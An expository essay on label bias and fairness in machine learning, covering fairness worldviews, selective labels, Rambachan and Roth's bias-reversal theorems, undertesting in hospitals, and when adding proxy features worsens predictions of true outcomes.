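In 2018, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show women 5% of the time. Google had changed its results to show more women. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) separates two meanings of bias that give different answers. Bias can mean a gap between a model's picture of the world and either the real world or an ideal one. By the first meaning, results with 5% women are unbiased and results with 50% are biased. The second meaning may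 reverse both judgments. According to the paper, machine learning research generally uses the second meaning, on the premise that all demographic groups should be treated equally.

How a developer should respond to historical bias depends on how the prediction will be used. For example, a model may correctly predict that children from poor districts are more likely to fail a mathematics course. If a school uses the scores to assign tutors, adjusting them to make the districts look equal would take help away from children who need it. A selective school could use the same scores, based on equally accurate labels, to reject those children, which would add to their disadvantage.

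Suresh and Guttag would leave the judgment to a range of people, including those the system affects. That seems right for a search engine, where the possible harm is stereotyping. It is less helpful to a lender or an employer, who needs a rule for accepting some people and rejecting others.

### Two assumptions about what the records show

Friedler and colleagues connect the choice of rule to beliefs about the records. They describe a decision as a path from the construct space of people's real qualities, through an *observed space* of measurements such as test scores, to a *decision space* of results such as admission or a predicted grade. Each space has distances between its points. They define a procedure as fair if any two people who are close together in the construct space receive decisions that are close together in the decision space.

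Nobody can observe the construct space to check this directly, so Friedler and colleagues consider two assumptions that could substitute for observation.

*What you see is what you get* is the assumption that measuring people barely changes the distances between them. If two applicants have abilities of 70 and 72, their test scores should also be about two points apart. If the scores are ten points apart, the test has distorted the distance by eight points.

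*We're all equal* is the assumption that groups have nearly the same distribution of qualities in the construct space, although individuals within each group differ. It doesn't cover how accurately those qualities are measured. People usually adopt it when they suspect *structural bias*, in which measurement distorts the distances between groups more than those within them. If a test took ten points off everyone in group B, its scores could still be used to compare members of group B with each other, but not with members of group A.

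Each assumption supports a different kind of rule. If the measurements are sound, a college can be fair by giving similar decisions to applicants with similar scores. A yes-or-no decision still cannot be fair to everyone, because any cutoff separates some nearly identical applicants. If the groups are equal, the college can avoid discrimination by giving each group the same overall distribution of decisions, however distorted the scores are.

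Friedler and colleagues show that both rules discriminate if group A really is somewhat stronger but the test exaggerates its lead. Equalizing the distributions puts group A at a disadvantage, while relying on the scores gives it more than its real lead would justify.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, connect the two assumptions to tests that developers use. They ask whether a model causes *disparity amplification*, meaning that it produces a larger difference between groups than exists in the construct, and whether a perfect model would pass a given test. By these standards, "we're all equal" supports *demographic parity*, which requires equal acceptance rates, and "what you see is what you get" supports *equalized odds*, which requires equal error rates.

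In the illness example, if each group has 200 sick people, a perfect classifier flags 20% of each and satisfies demographic parity. If instead the diagnoses are complete, a perfect classifier flags 12% of group A and 6% of group B. It then fails demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds, because it makes no errors in either group.

It also shows what happens when the assumption is wrong. If the diagnoses are complete and a developer insists on equal rates anyway, no model can average more than 97% accuracy across the two groups, because their error rates must add up to at least the six-point difference in diagnoses. If the groups are equally ill and the developer trusts the diagnoses, a model that flags exactly the diagnosed people will satisfy equalized odds but flag one group six points more often than the other.

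Calibration offers weaker protection, even when the labels are correct. Yeom and Tschantz construct a case in which half of each group has the outcome. The model gives everyone in one group a score of 50%. In the other group, it could give about 98% of people a score of 51% and the rest zero. All the scores are calibrated, but a cutoff between 50% and 51% accepts almost everyone in the second group and nobody in the first.

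### Objections and replies

People who share an assumption about the records can still disagree about which rule follows from it. Yeom and Tschantz report that the philosopher Reuben Binns paired the assumption "what you see is what you get" with calibration. He reasoned that if calibrated scores accurately describe applicants' qualifications, nobody will lose out to a less qualified person. Binns was concerned with the order of individuals, whereas Yeom and Tschantz focused on the size of the difference between groups.

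Both assumptions are also extreme. Yeom and Tschantz think neither is likely to hold in practice, and propose a range between them in which some fraction α of the recorded difference is real. If α is one half in the illness example, three of the six points are real and a model may show a difference of up to three. Setting α too low reduces accuracy, and setting it too high allows amplification. This approach is more realistic, but α is hard to choose because it cannot be determined from the records.

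Friedler and colleagues let "we're all equal" mean either of two things. Groups may really have the same abilities, or they may differ for reasons outside their members' control, such as the quality of local schools, and deserve to be treated as if they were the same. The mathematics is identical in both cases, but Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) object in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that the moral questions are different. They distinguish measurement bias from *life's bias*, which acts on people between birth and the decision, so that groups born with similar potential end up with different abilities. A more recent thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), describes similar potential at birth as equality in a "potential space" that comes before the construct space.

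Hertweck and colleagues conclude that such an injustice does not always justify equal acceptance rates. If a hospital chooses surgeons with an unfair test that hides the skill of one group, equal rates could bring in surgeons who are just as good. But if unfair schooling has left fewer people in that group with the necessary skill, equal rates could put patients at risk, and training would be the better remedy. Under Friedler's second reading of "we're all equal", the same rule would apply in both cases, which is a good reason to distinguish the two readings.

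Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a demographic parity test cannot distinguish unjustified bias from a difference that legitimate features explain. If a ranking of job applicants favours men only because more of the men have a relevant degree, the ranking still fails the test. Ferrara instead checks whether ranking is still associated with group among people with the same job-related features.

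This is an improvement if those features mean the same thing for everyone, which is a version of the "what you see is what you get" assumption. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) starts from the opposite concern, that the same aptitude may produce different records in different groups, so treating people fairly may require treating different records alike. For example, a firm that counts only years of continuous employment could pass Ferrara's test and still undervalue equally skilled women who took time off to raise children.

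Some researchers have asked the public instead. When the groups' performance was equal or not stated, participants in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) consistently preferred models that treated the groups identically. They also considered how much data was available for each group. The paper concludes that developers should be careful about enforcing strict equality where groups differ. But people can only react to the differences they are told about, and in practice the evidence for those differences usually comes from the same labels that are in doubt.

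*Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) argues that bias always depends on a reference worldview. Two observers with different beliefs about what causes what in the data can disagree about whether the same model satisfies demographic parity. But evidence can settle some of these disagreements. A clinic could test a random sample from both groups to learn whether the true rates of illness are 20% in both or 12% in one and 6% in the other. A medical school could not use such a test to decide how far it should make up for the poor schooling of some of its applicants.

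## How does the choice of cases change what is learned?

A clinic that tests a random sample of people learns something about the whole population it sampled from. Developers usually have to work with the cases an organisation already has on file, and they choose which people, places and years to include. Some people are missing from the files, and others are in them without a recorded outcome.

### Old records and small groups

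Records can mislead simply because they are old. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) used data on 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on those born from 1979 to 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s, who came of age after a long fall in crime. A model with six features matched the older group's arrest rates almost exactly but overpredicted the younger group's by about 89%. A model with 35 features still overpredicted the younger group's rates by 56%.

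The predictions were too high for White, Black and Latino participants alike, so racial bias doesn't explain the error. Scaling down every score would not have fixed it either, because the ranking of people changed too. Across eight comparisons, an average of only 53% of the younger people whom the old models placed in the top quarter for risk were also there according to models trained on their own generation. (Some of this disagreement may come from the small sample, since models trained on different people will always differ a little.)

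A model may learn a rule that fits most of the sample but not a small group within it. For example, an employer might have files on 900 younger and 100 older staff, with half of each group holding a recent sales certificate. Among the younger staff, 80% of those with the certificate and 20% of those without it do the job well. Among the older staff, who learned the work before the certificate existed, the figures are 40% and 60%. Across the whole sample, 76% of holders and 24% of the others do well, so a model with the certificate as its only feature will recommend only the holders. It will be right for 80% of the younger staff but only 40% of the older ones, which is less accurate than random guessing.

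Adding more older people would not be enough. With 500 people in each group, 60% of certificate holders would do well, compared with 40% of the others, so the rule would stay the same. The model would also need people's ages, or a feature that reveals them, as input. The number of older people would then matter, because an estimate based on 50 older certificate holders could easily be wrong by seven percentage points.

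Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how much it matters in practice when people are missing from the training data. In eight comparisons using well-known datasets, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data and left the test data unchanged. They then measured the gap between groups in the share of positive cases that the model found. Removing members of the group widened this gap significantly in only two of the eight comparisons. The table shows this result beside the effect of false labels.

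| Change to the training data | Gap between men and women, income data | Gap between men and women, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 1 point |
| 80% of women removed | 9 points | 3 points |
| All women removed | 21 points | 6 points |
| 20% of women's positive labels made negative | 21 points | 9 points |
| 80% of women's positive labels made negative | 52 points | 40 points |

When 20% of the group's positive labels were false, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight comparisons, though most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. These results suggest that in most of the datasets a pattern learned from one group worked about as well for the other. The certificate example shows that this won't always be true. The test labels were also the original records, which may themselves have contained errors.

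### Selective labels

People are often missing from outcome data because of an earlier decision about them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, call outcomes selectively labelled when human decisions determine which ones can be observed. Besides the hiring and bail cases already mentioned, Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, list examples from medical testing, child welfare, policing, lending, financial auditing and wildlife conservation. Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes by estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference.

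The problem affects testing as well as training. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve. If a developer holds back some of the files for testing, the same people will therefore be missing from both the training and test sets.

When a model is trained only on cases whose outcomes were observed, the harm depends on what the decision-makers knew. Suppose judges deciding whom to release before trial looked only at age and past arrests, and some were stricter than others. The defendants they released would then resemble the detained defendants with the same age and record. A model could learn the right risk for each combination, unless every judge detained everyone with it, leaving no outcomes to learn from. But judges also see how defendants behave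 in court and whether their families come. If they use this information well, the people they release will be safer than the people they detain with the same age and record, and a model trained on the released defendants will underestimate the risk of the detained ones.

### A model of prejudiced searches

St George's program copied its selectors' prejudice because its label was their decision. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) asked what happens when prejudice affects only which cases enter the sample. They describe police officers who decide which pedestrians to search for drugs, weapons or other contraband.

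The records contain features X of each stop, such as the person's age and sex and the time and place, and the person's race R, which is 1 for Black people and 0 for White people. The officer also sees unrecorded features U, such as the person's behavior. Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband. The officer uses X, U and R to correctly estimate the chance that Y is 1.

An officer gains 1 unit of satisfaction from finding contraband and pays a cost c for every search, so an unprejudiced officer searches anyone whose chance of carrying is at least c. A prejudiced officer also gains an amount τ from searching a Black person, whatever the result. This lowers the threshold for Black people, and the officer searches whenever

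P(Y = 1 | X, U, R) ≥ c − τR.

The developer later sees X, R and whether a search took place, but sees Y only for the people whom officers searched.

Suppose 300 Black pedestrians look the same in the recorded data but belong to three types of 100 people each, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 of carrying contraband. Officers can tell the types apart by their behaviour. If c is 0.4, unprejudiced officers search only the third type. The threshold falls to 0.25 if τ is 0.15, and to 0.05 if τ is 0.35.

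The developer could train three models on the results. The first predicts contraband using only the people officers searched, the second predicts the decision to search, and the third predicts contraband for everyone, with unsearched people labeled as carrying none.

| Search threshold | People searched | People found with contraband | Predicted contraband, searched people only | Predicted chance of a search | Predicted contraband, unsearched counted as innocent |
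|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 90 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

As the officers become more prejudiced, the first model's prediction falls and the other two rise.

### Why the predictions move in opposite directions

The falling prediction is an example of Rambachan and Roth's Theorem 1. For any given set of recorded features, the predicted risk of Black people in the searched sample falls or stays the same as τ rises, while the prediction for White people doesn't change. (It can stay the same because lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.15, for instance, adds nobody to the searches.)

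The proof splits the prediction into two parts. One is the average risk of everyone with those features, which is 30% in the example. The other is the average effect, among the people searched, of the behaviour the officer saw. Behaviour lowers the risk of the first type by 20 points, leaves the second unchanged and raises the third by 20 points. When officers search only the third type, the average effect is 20 points and the prediction is 50%. When they also search the second type, the average effect falls to 10 points and the prediction to 40%. When they search everyone, the effects average to zero and the prediction is 30%.

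Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. Suppose the police replace their officers' judgment with a rule to search anyone whose predicted risk is at least 45%. If the officers had been fair, the police would now search everyone in the example. If the officers had been prejudiced, the police would search none of the Black pedestrians but would still search White pedestrians with the same features and true risk, because the White pedestrians' predicted risk would still be 50%.

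A favourable prediction isn't necessarily accurate, or the reverse. The true rate is 30% for both races, so a model trained on searches by the most prejudiced officers is right about Black people but predicts a rate 20 points too high for White people. Rambachan and Roth argue only, without claiming that any of these rules is fair, that if the rule is unfair to Black people when trained on searches by prejudiced officers, it would be even more unfair when trained on searches by unprejudiced ones.

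Theorems 2 and 3 (numbered 3 and 4 in the published version) cover the other two models. Theorem 2 concerns a model of the search decision. The model's predictions for Black people rise or stay the same as prejudice grows, because officers search more of them.

The same conclusion holds for a model that counts unsearched people as innocent (Theorem 3). As prejudice grows, officers find more of the contraband that Black people carry, so the prediction for Black people gets closer to the truth. But the prediction for White people stays at 17%, because officers never search two of the three types. Black people then appear almost twice as risky as White people who are equally likely to carry contraband. If police act on such predictions, the next set of records may repeat the pattern.

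The direction of the effect therefore depends on whether prejudice alters the label or only which cases are in the sample. A developer can choose between these models by selecting which cases to include, without changing any facts in the files.

### Hiring, where prejudice raises the bar

The result carries over to hiring with the signs reversed, because prejudiced managers hire fewer of the people they dislike, whereas prejudiced police search more of them. For example, a manager might see equal numbers of three types of applicant, whose files are identical but whose chances of doing the job well are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. He can tell the types apart at interview. He requires a chance of at least 0.25 from men, so he hires all three types, but at least 0.6 from women, so he hires only those with a chance of 0.7.

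Of the people he hires, 50% of the men and 70% of the women do well, so a model trained on their performance will score women higher than men with the same file. A model trained on his hiring decisions will instead score men at 100% and women at 33%. A model that counts rejected applicants as failures will score men at 50% and women at 23%.

As the manager's prejudice grows, the first model becomes less accurate about women, whose true average is 50%, but the error works in their favour. Rambachan and Roth note that the opposite can also happen. If a manager deliberately sets a lower hiring standard for a group, as under some affirmative action policies, the people hired from that group will perform worse on average, and a model trained on their performance may disadvantage later applicants from the group.

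### A simulation with New York searches

Rambachan and Roth tested their predictions on records from Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York programme that let police stop and search people in the street. The data covered more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They kept only the searches of Black people and non-Hispanic White people.

They used half of these searches to fit a model that predicted who was carrying contraband from age, sex, build, time, place, race and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object". They then applied the model to the other half and pretended that officers had not searched people below a certain predicted risk. By setting different thresholds for the two races, they could create as much prejudice as they wanted. They always kept half of the searches and varied the Black share of those from 80% to 95%.

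Finally, they trained the three kinds of model on each altered dataset, leaving out the officer's reason to serve as U. As prejudice increased, fewer Black people fell into the top half of predicted risk in the model trained only on searched people, but more did in the other two models.

The simulation shows that the effect is large enough to appear in realistic data with ordinary statistical methods. It is much weaker evidence about real officers, because the researchers created the prejudice in the form that their theory assumes. Keeping the number of searches fixed also strengthened the effect, because the researchers had to raise the threshold for searching White people in order to search more Black people. White people's predicted risk therefore rose while Black people's fell.

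### When the reversal fails

The theory assumes that the outcome is measured without bias. In policing, an officer could break this assumption by planting evidence on Black people or ignoring contraband carried by White people. In hiring, biased ratings can cancel the reversal. The managers in the first section gave high ratings to 90% of the men who did well, only 70% of the women who did well, and about 7% of the people who did not. If they rated the staff in the hiring example above, 51% of the women and 48% of the men would receive high ratings, although 70% of the women and 50% of the men did well. If the hiring bar for women had been 0.4 instead of 0.6, 45% of the women would receive high ratings, and a model trained on the ratings would favour men even though 60% of the women did well, compared with 50% of the men.

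The reversal also depends on the decision-maker having useful information that isn't in the files. Without it, there is no hidden selection to distort the sample. Rambachan and Roth prove that the theorems still hold when the decision-maker's judgment contains random errors, as long as the errors are unrelated to the hidden information and the outcome. Theorem 1 also requires the errors to satisfy a technical condition, which normally distributed errors do. But they warn that the result may change if a decision-maker judges one group less accurately than another.

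For example, a manager might hire a third of the men and a third of the women from a pool of equally able applicants, choosing the best men but picking women at random because the manager can't judge their ability. Then 70% of the hired men and 50% of the hired women would do well, and a model trained on their performance would favour men. Women would be at a disadvantage because the manager judged them less accurately, whether from prejudice or mere unfamiliarity, and not because the manager held them to a higher standard.

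In the basic theory, the model can use race as a feature. If it cannot, and the other features don't fully reveal race, searches driven by prejudice against one group may also change the predictions for others. Suppose prejudiced officers search additional Black people in a mostly White neighbourhood and find little contraband. This lowers the predicted risk of everyone stopped there, most of whom are White. Rambachan and Roth show that the gap in predicted risk between the races can then move in either direction.

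The theorems describe a model with unlimited data, but in practice a prejudiced employer may have hired only three women with a given background. Their average performance would be a poor guide to how others with that background would perform, and if the employer had hired none, there would be no performance data to average.

### Adjusting for fairness on selected records

Rambachan and Roth consider a developer who uses the predictions as they are. Developers may also adjust a model to make equal errors in each group, but selective records can make that adjustment fail. For example, a lender may want to approve 90% of the creditworthy applicants in each of two groups. In the past, it lent to people in group A with scores above 50 but required a score of 80 from group B. It might set cutoffs of 55 and 82 because they would approve 90% of the borrowers in each group whom it knows to be creditworthy.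 But those cutoffs would reject every creditworthy applicant in group B with a score from 55 to 81, while approving group A applicants with the same scores.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, found a similar problem in the New York records. They trained a model to choose whom to search for weapons and adjusted it so that it targeted 11% of innocent people in each of five racial groups. Then they reweighted the data to match the racial make-up and population of each police precinct, since police make far more stops in some places than others. They estimated that, in the city as a whole, the model would target 11% of innocent White people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people, 16% of people in other groups and 20% of White Hispanic people.

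Kallus and Zhou had no data on people whom police never stopped, so these estimates depend on the strong assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, such people would have the same recorded features as those who were stopped, including the reasons for suspicion. Most people walking down a street give police no such reasons, so the direction of the finding is more believable than the exact percentages.

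The result doesn't contradict bias reversal, although both papers use the same programme's data. Kallus and Zhou assumed that officers chose people using only recorded facts, so the model's risk estimate for each file was correct and the problem was the wrong mix of files. In Rambachan and Roth's theory, unrecorded facts make the risk estimates themselves wrong. Real records could have both problems. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) continues work on how to measure accuracy and fairness in such cases.

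### Untested patients

Many medical researchers define an illness by a laboratory result and treat untested patients as healthy, which is similar to counting unsearched people as innocent. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) uses the term *disparate censorship* for cases where doctors also test one group more often than another. The proxy label is then Y' = Y × T, where T is 1 if the patient was tested and 0 otherwise.

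Unequal testing can be justified, since one group may be healthier. Chang and colleagues therefore reserve the word *undertesting* for cases where doctors test members of one group less often than members of another who are equally likely to be ill. Even undertesting doesn't always make a model worse for the group. If doctors miss no sick patients as a result, the labels remain correct. If the groups have the same features and the same link between features and illness, the model cannot tell them apart, so it ranks patients equally well in both.

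In simulations, when doctors undertested the group with more illness, the data lost many of the positive cases, so the model ranked patients less well in one group than in the other. Undertesting the healthier group had little effect. The gap also grew when the signs of illness differed between the groups, as they can for heart attacks in women and men, and the testing rule didn't account for those differences. The simulations were simple, however, and assumed that the features perfectly identify who is sick.

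Hospitals test Black and White patients at different rates, although much of the difference may be due to differences between the patients. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) studied emergency visits at hospitals in Boston and Michigan. In Boston, doctors ordered a complete blood count at 69.6% of White patients' visits and 60.5% of Black patients' visits. When the researchers compared patients of the same age, sex, main complaint and assessed urgency, the gap shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. In the same matched comparison, doctors ordered troponin, a test used to detect heart damage, for 19.3% of Black patients and 17.2% of White patients. The Michigan results were similar.

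In the matched Boston visits, doctors ordered blood cultures, which detect serious infections, for 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients. If both groups were equally likely to be infected and doctors chose whom to test at random within each group, Black patients would have about 8% fewer recorded infections. That difference is far smaller than the twofold difference in the earlier illness example. The study couldn't determine which patients needed a test, so some of the gap in testing might come from unnecessary tests of White patients.

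A developer could avoid false negatives by training only on patients who had the test. But in these data that would discard about 90% of the visits, and Chang and Wiens warn that the resulting model may not work for untested patients. They propose estimating the missing results instead. Training only on tested patients would also bring back the hidden selection in Theorem 1, because doctors order blood cultures for people who look ill in ways that may not be in the file.

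## Do more features bring a prediction closer to the truth?

If the label differs from the true outcome, adding a feature can improve a model's predictions of the label but worsen its predictions of the outcome. Adding features is still an obvious remedy where doctors and police act on facts missing from the file. Developers also have another reason to add them. Given enough data, an extra feature can't make a model worse at predicting its label, because the fitting procedure can give a useless feature a weight of zero.

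### Two senses of "proxy feature"

A feature can be a proxy for the construct. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of measuring job stability by the number of days someone worked in the past three years. This count understates the stability of women who took maternity leave, so it is less accurate for them than for other people.

A feature can also be a proxy for a protected trait, as a US zip code can be for race. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, separates the claim that the zip code could reveal race from the claim that a particular model uses it for that purpose. The difference matters because almost every feature correlates somewhat with race. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates strongly with race, but a model that uses the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia is using what it shows about the disease. Days worked can be a proxy in both senses,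 since a gap in the count is a poor sign of instability but a fairly good sign that the person is a woman.

A protected trait can also stand in for something unprotected. Tschantz notes that the legal scholar Deborah Hellman studied such cases, as when an employer treats sex as a sign of physical strength.

### What remains after the trait is gone

Deleting the column for sex or race achieves little if a model can infer the trait from the other columns. To measure how well models can do this, Ceccon and colleagues trained some to predict the protected trait from the remaining features. They checked how often a model gave a random member of the group a higher score than a random non-member, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The table shows these results alongside the damage from false labels, measured as before by the gap between groups in the share of positive cases that the model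 found.

| Data and trait | Success at identifying the trait | Gap with original labels | Gap when all the group's positive labels are made negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 99.8% | 1 point | 48 points |
| Income, sex | 93% | 8 points | 55 points |
| Reoffending, race | 69% | 17 points | 15 points |
| Employment, race | 68% | 5 points | 9 points |

A model can single out a group for lower scores only if its features show who belongs to it. In the employment data they mostly didn't, so the false labels also reduced the share of positive cases the model found in the other group. When the researchers removed the features most correlated with group membership, one at a time, the false labels had less effect on the gap between the groups.

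Written documents are especially revealing. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They turned each applicant's CV, essays, transcripts and references into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the content of a text. A model could identify gender from the embeddings with 99.6% success by the measure above, even though there was no column for gender. When the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious cues before making the embeddings, the figure was still 81.3%.

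To see what this does to predictions, they treated the admissions officers' scores, from 4 to 20, as the true outcome. They made a biased label by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting b from women's. They then rewrote the applications with male or female cues and compared the model's predictions for the two versions. In theory, the advantage of the male version is

−0.64 + 2b × 0.91.

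The rewriting changes the estimated probability that the applicant is a man by 0.91. If b is one point, the male version of the same application scores about 1.2 points higher. When b was 2.5, almost no women were among the top 20% of applicants.

### Merits that nobody recorded

The −0.64 in that formula is odd because it means that a model trained on the unaltered scores favoured women, though the estimate is imprecise. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings failed to capture some merits that were more common among female applicants, such as a record of public service, so the model used signs that an applicant was female as a proxy for those merits. Hellman described this kind of case, which can occur even when the labels are unbiased.

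Features that are too coarse can also harm capable people whose ability they don't reflect. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer knows only whether each applicant attended a well-known college. Fifty of the men and 50 of the women would do the job well. Forty of the capable men attended such a college, but only 20 of the capable women did, as did 10 of the less capable applicants of each sex. Then 75% of the graduates of these colleges would do well, compared with 33% of the other applicants. If the employer requires at least a 50% chance of doing well, it accepts only the graduates. It therefore accepts 80% of the capable men and 40% of the capable women, even if its labels are perfect.

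Adding sex as a feature would raise the estimate for women from other colleges to 43%, which is still too low. A sample of each applicant's work could show which 30 of these women are capable. With sound labels, a more informative feature can make the model more accurate and fairer.

Unrecorded merits also complicate removing a trait's influence. One method averages the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. Isley and colleagues found that this produced a class with fewer women and weaker academic records than the class chosen by a model built on the features admissions officers considered important. Without averaging, the model had used female cues to credit women for merits missing from the embeddings, and averaging removed that credit. Another method adjusts the embeddings until they no longer correlate with gender. This pushes the model towards admitting men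 and women in proportion to their numbers, which disadvantages whichever group has the stronger applicants.

### A rule for leaving a feature out

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel call putting every available feature into a model the "kitchen sink" approach. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), they worked out when this makes predictions of the true outcome worse. As before, Y is the true outcome and Y' is the proxy label. Let X be the features already in the model and Z the features the developer might add. The simple model predicts the average of Y' for people with the same X, written S = E[Y' | X]. The complex model also uses Z, so its prediction is C = E[Y' | X, Z].

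Theorem 1 compares their average squared errors when both are tested against the true outcome:

E[(C − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] = G − 2E[Cov(C, Y | X)].

G is how much Z reduces the squared error in predicting the proxy label, and it can't be negative. The covariance, Cov, is positive if, among people with the same X, the complex model's predictions tend to be higher for those whose true outcome is higher. If Cov is zero or negative, the right-hand side can't be negative, so the simple model is at least as accurate as the complex one, and strictly more accurate if their predictions differ.

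The published proof expands the squared errors and applies standard rules about averages and variances. A simpler way to see the result is to treat the complex prediction as the simple prediction plus an adjustment. Among people with the same X, the adjustments average to zero, because Z only raises some predictions and lowers others. Each adjustment adds its square to the error, and these squares add up to G. The adjustments can offset this only by moving predictions in the direction of the true outcomes, which reduces the error by twice the covariance. If the adjustments are unrelated to the true outcomes or go against them, they only add error.

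Corollary 1 applies this to a single feature, Z, that enters the complex model with a constant weight. A developer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it correlates with the proxy label but is either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction. The theorem also rules out some features that this test doesn't, because it implies that Z helps only if its covariance with the true outcome has the same sign as its covariance with the proxy and is more than half as large.

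The usual advice to include every feature holds when Y' equals Y plus an error that is independent of both X and Z. Adding features then never makes the best prediction worse, even if the error doesn't average zero, as when managers rate everyone five points too high. But if managers underrate women, adding a feature that helps identify women can make the prediction worse.

### Neighbourhood and arrests

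Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the rule with an artificial model of crime. It contains a person's behaviour in two periods, arrests in the same two periods, and the level of policing in the person's neighbourhood. All of these have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Four numbers link them:

- α is the direct effect of neighbourhood policing on arrests.
- β is the effect of neighbourhood on criminal behaviour.
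- γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests in the same period.
- δ is the link between a person's earlier and later behaviour, apart from the neighbourhood.

The developer sees arrests and neighbourhood but not behaviour. Let α, γ and δ be 0.4 and β be 0, so people behave the same way everywhere but police make more arrests in some areas. Neighbourhood then has a covariance of 0.4 with arrests in either period and 0 with behaviour. Past arrests have a covariance of α² + γ²δ = 0.224 with future arrests and γδ = 0.16 with future behaviour.

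Once past arrests are known, neighbourhood adds only the part of its covariance with the target that does not pass through past arrests. This remaining covariance is 0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4 = +0.31 for future arrests and 0 − 0.16 × 0.4 = −0.064 for future behaviour. Because the signs differ, the developer should leave neighbourhood out.

The same formulas give the average squared error of each model:

| Model trained on future arrests | Error for future arrests | Error for future behaviour |
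|---|---|---|
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| Past arrests only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Same average prediction for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding neighbourhood gives the most accurate predictions of arrests but the least accurate predictions of behaviour. A judge would predict defendants' behaviour more accurately by assuming that they were all average.

An example with two people helps explain the minus sign. Each has three past arrests, but police in one area make an arrest for every 10 offences and police in the other for every 30. Those rates suggest about 30 offences by the person in the heavily policed area and 90 by the other. If past behaviour is a guide, the person in the heavily policed area is less likely to offend again, but may be more likely to be arrested again. In that case, a model trained on arrests will raise that person's score, even though it should be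 the lower of the two. Statisticians call past arrests a *collider* here, meaning a variable with two causes, in this case offending and policing. Once the number of past arrests is fixed, more of one cause implies less of the other.

Neighbourhood may also affect behaviour. If the other three numbers stay the same, including neighbourhood starts to help when β reaches about 0.38, which is nearly as large as the direct effect of policing on arrests.

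### Two case studies

The developer can use the records to calculate how a feature relates to the proxy label, but usually has to assume how it relates to the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried a range of these assumptions on records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county from 2013 to 2019. Their simple model predicted a new arrest from age and the number of past arrests. Their complex model also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

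The records didn't show who committed new offences, so the researchers simulated this. They gave each person a probability of offending equal to

logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ),

where logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability, Z is 1 for a high-arrest district and 0 elsewhere, and ρ is the assumed link between district and offending. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending if the arrest was in an ordinary district. In a high-arrest district the chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is 1.

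The simple model ranked people better when ρ was negative, and the complex model ranked them better when ρ was sufficiently positive. This shows how much the comparison depends on ρ but gives no evidence of its real value. A district may have many arrests because it has many police or because it has more crime, and ρ would differ between the two cases. The simulation also used weights for age and past arrests from a model of new arrests, which assumes that those two features relate to offending much as they relate to arrest.

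For the health-care programme discussed earlier, which used cost as a proxy for need, a better measure of the outcome was available. The researchers used the public version of the data, which protects privacy by replacing real patients with artificial ones that have similar statistical patterns. They compared two models that predicted future costs. One used 150 predictors, including current health, past costs, age, sex and race. The other used only the 128 that described current health.

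The researchers counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic illnesses the following year. At every programme size they examined, the simple model, with 128 predictors, found more of these high-need patients and selected more Black patients. Past costs help to predict future costs partly because some people have easier access to care, but that information doesn't help to identify the sickest patients. The simple model left out both past costs and demographic facts, so the comparison doesn't show which of them did more harm.

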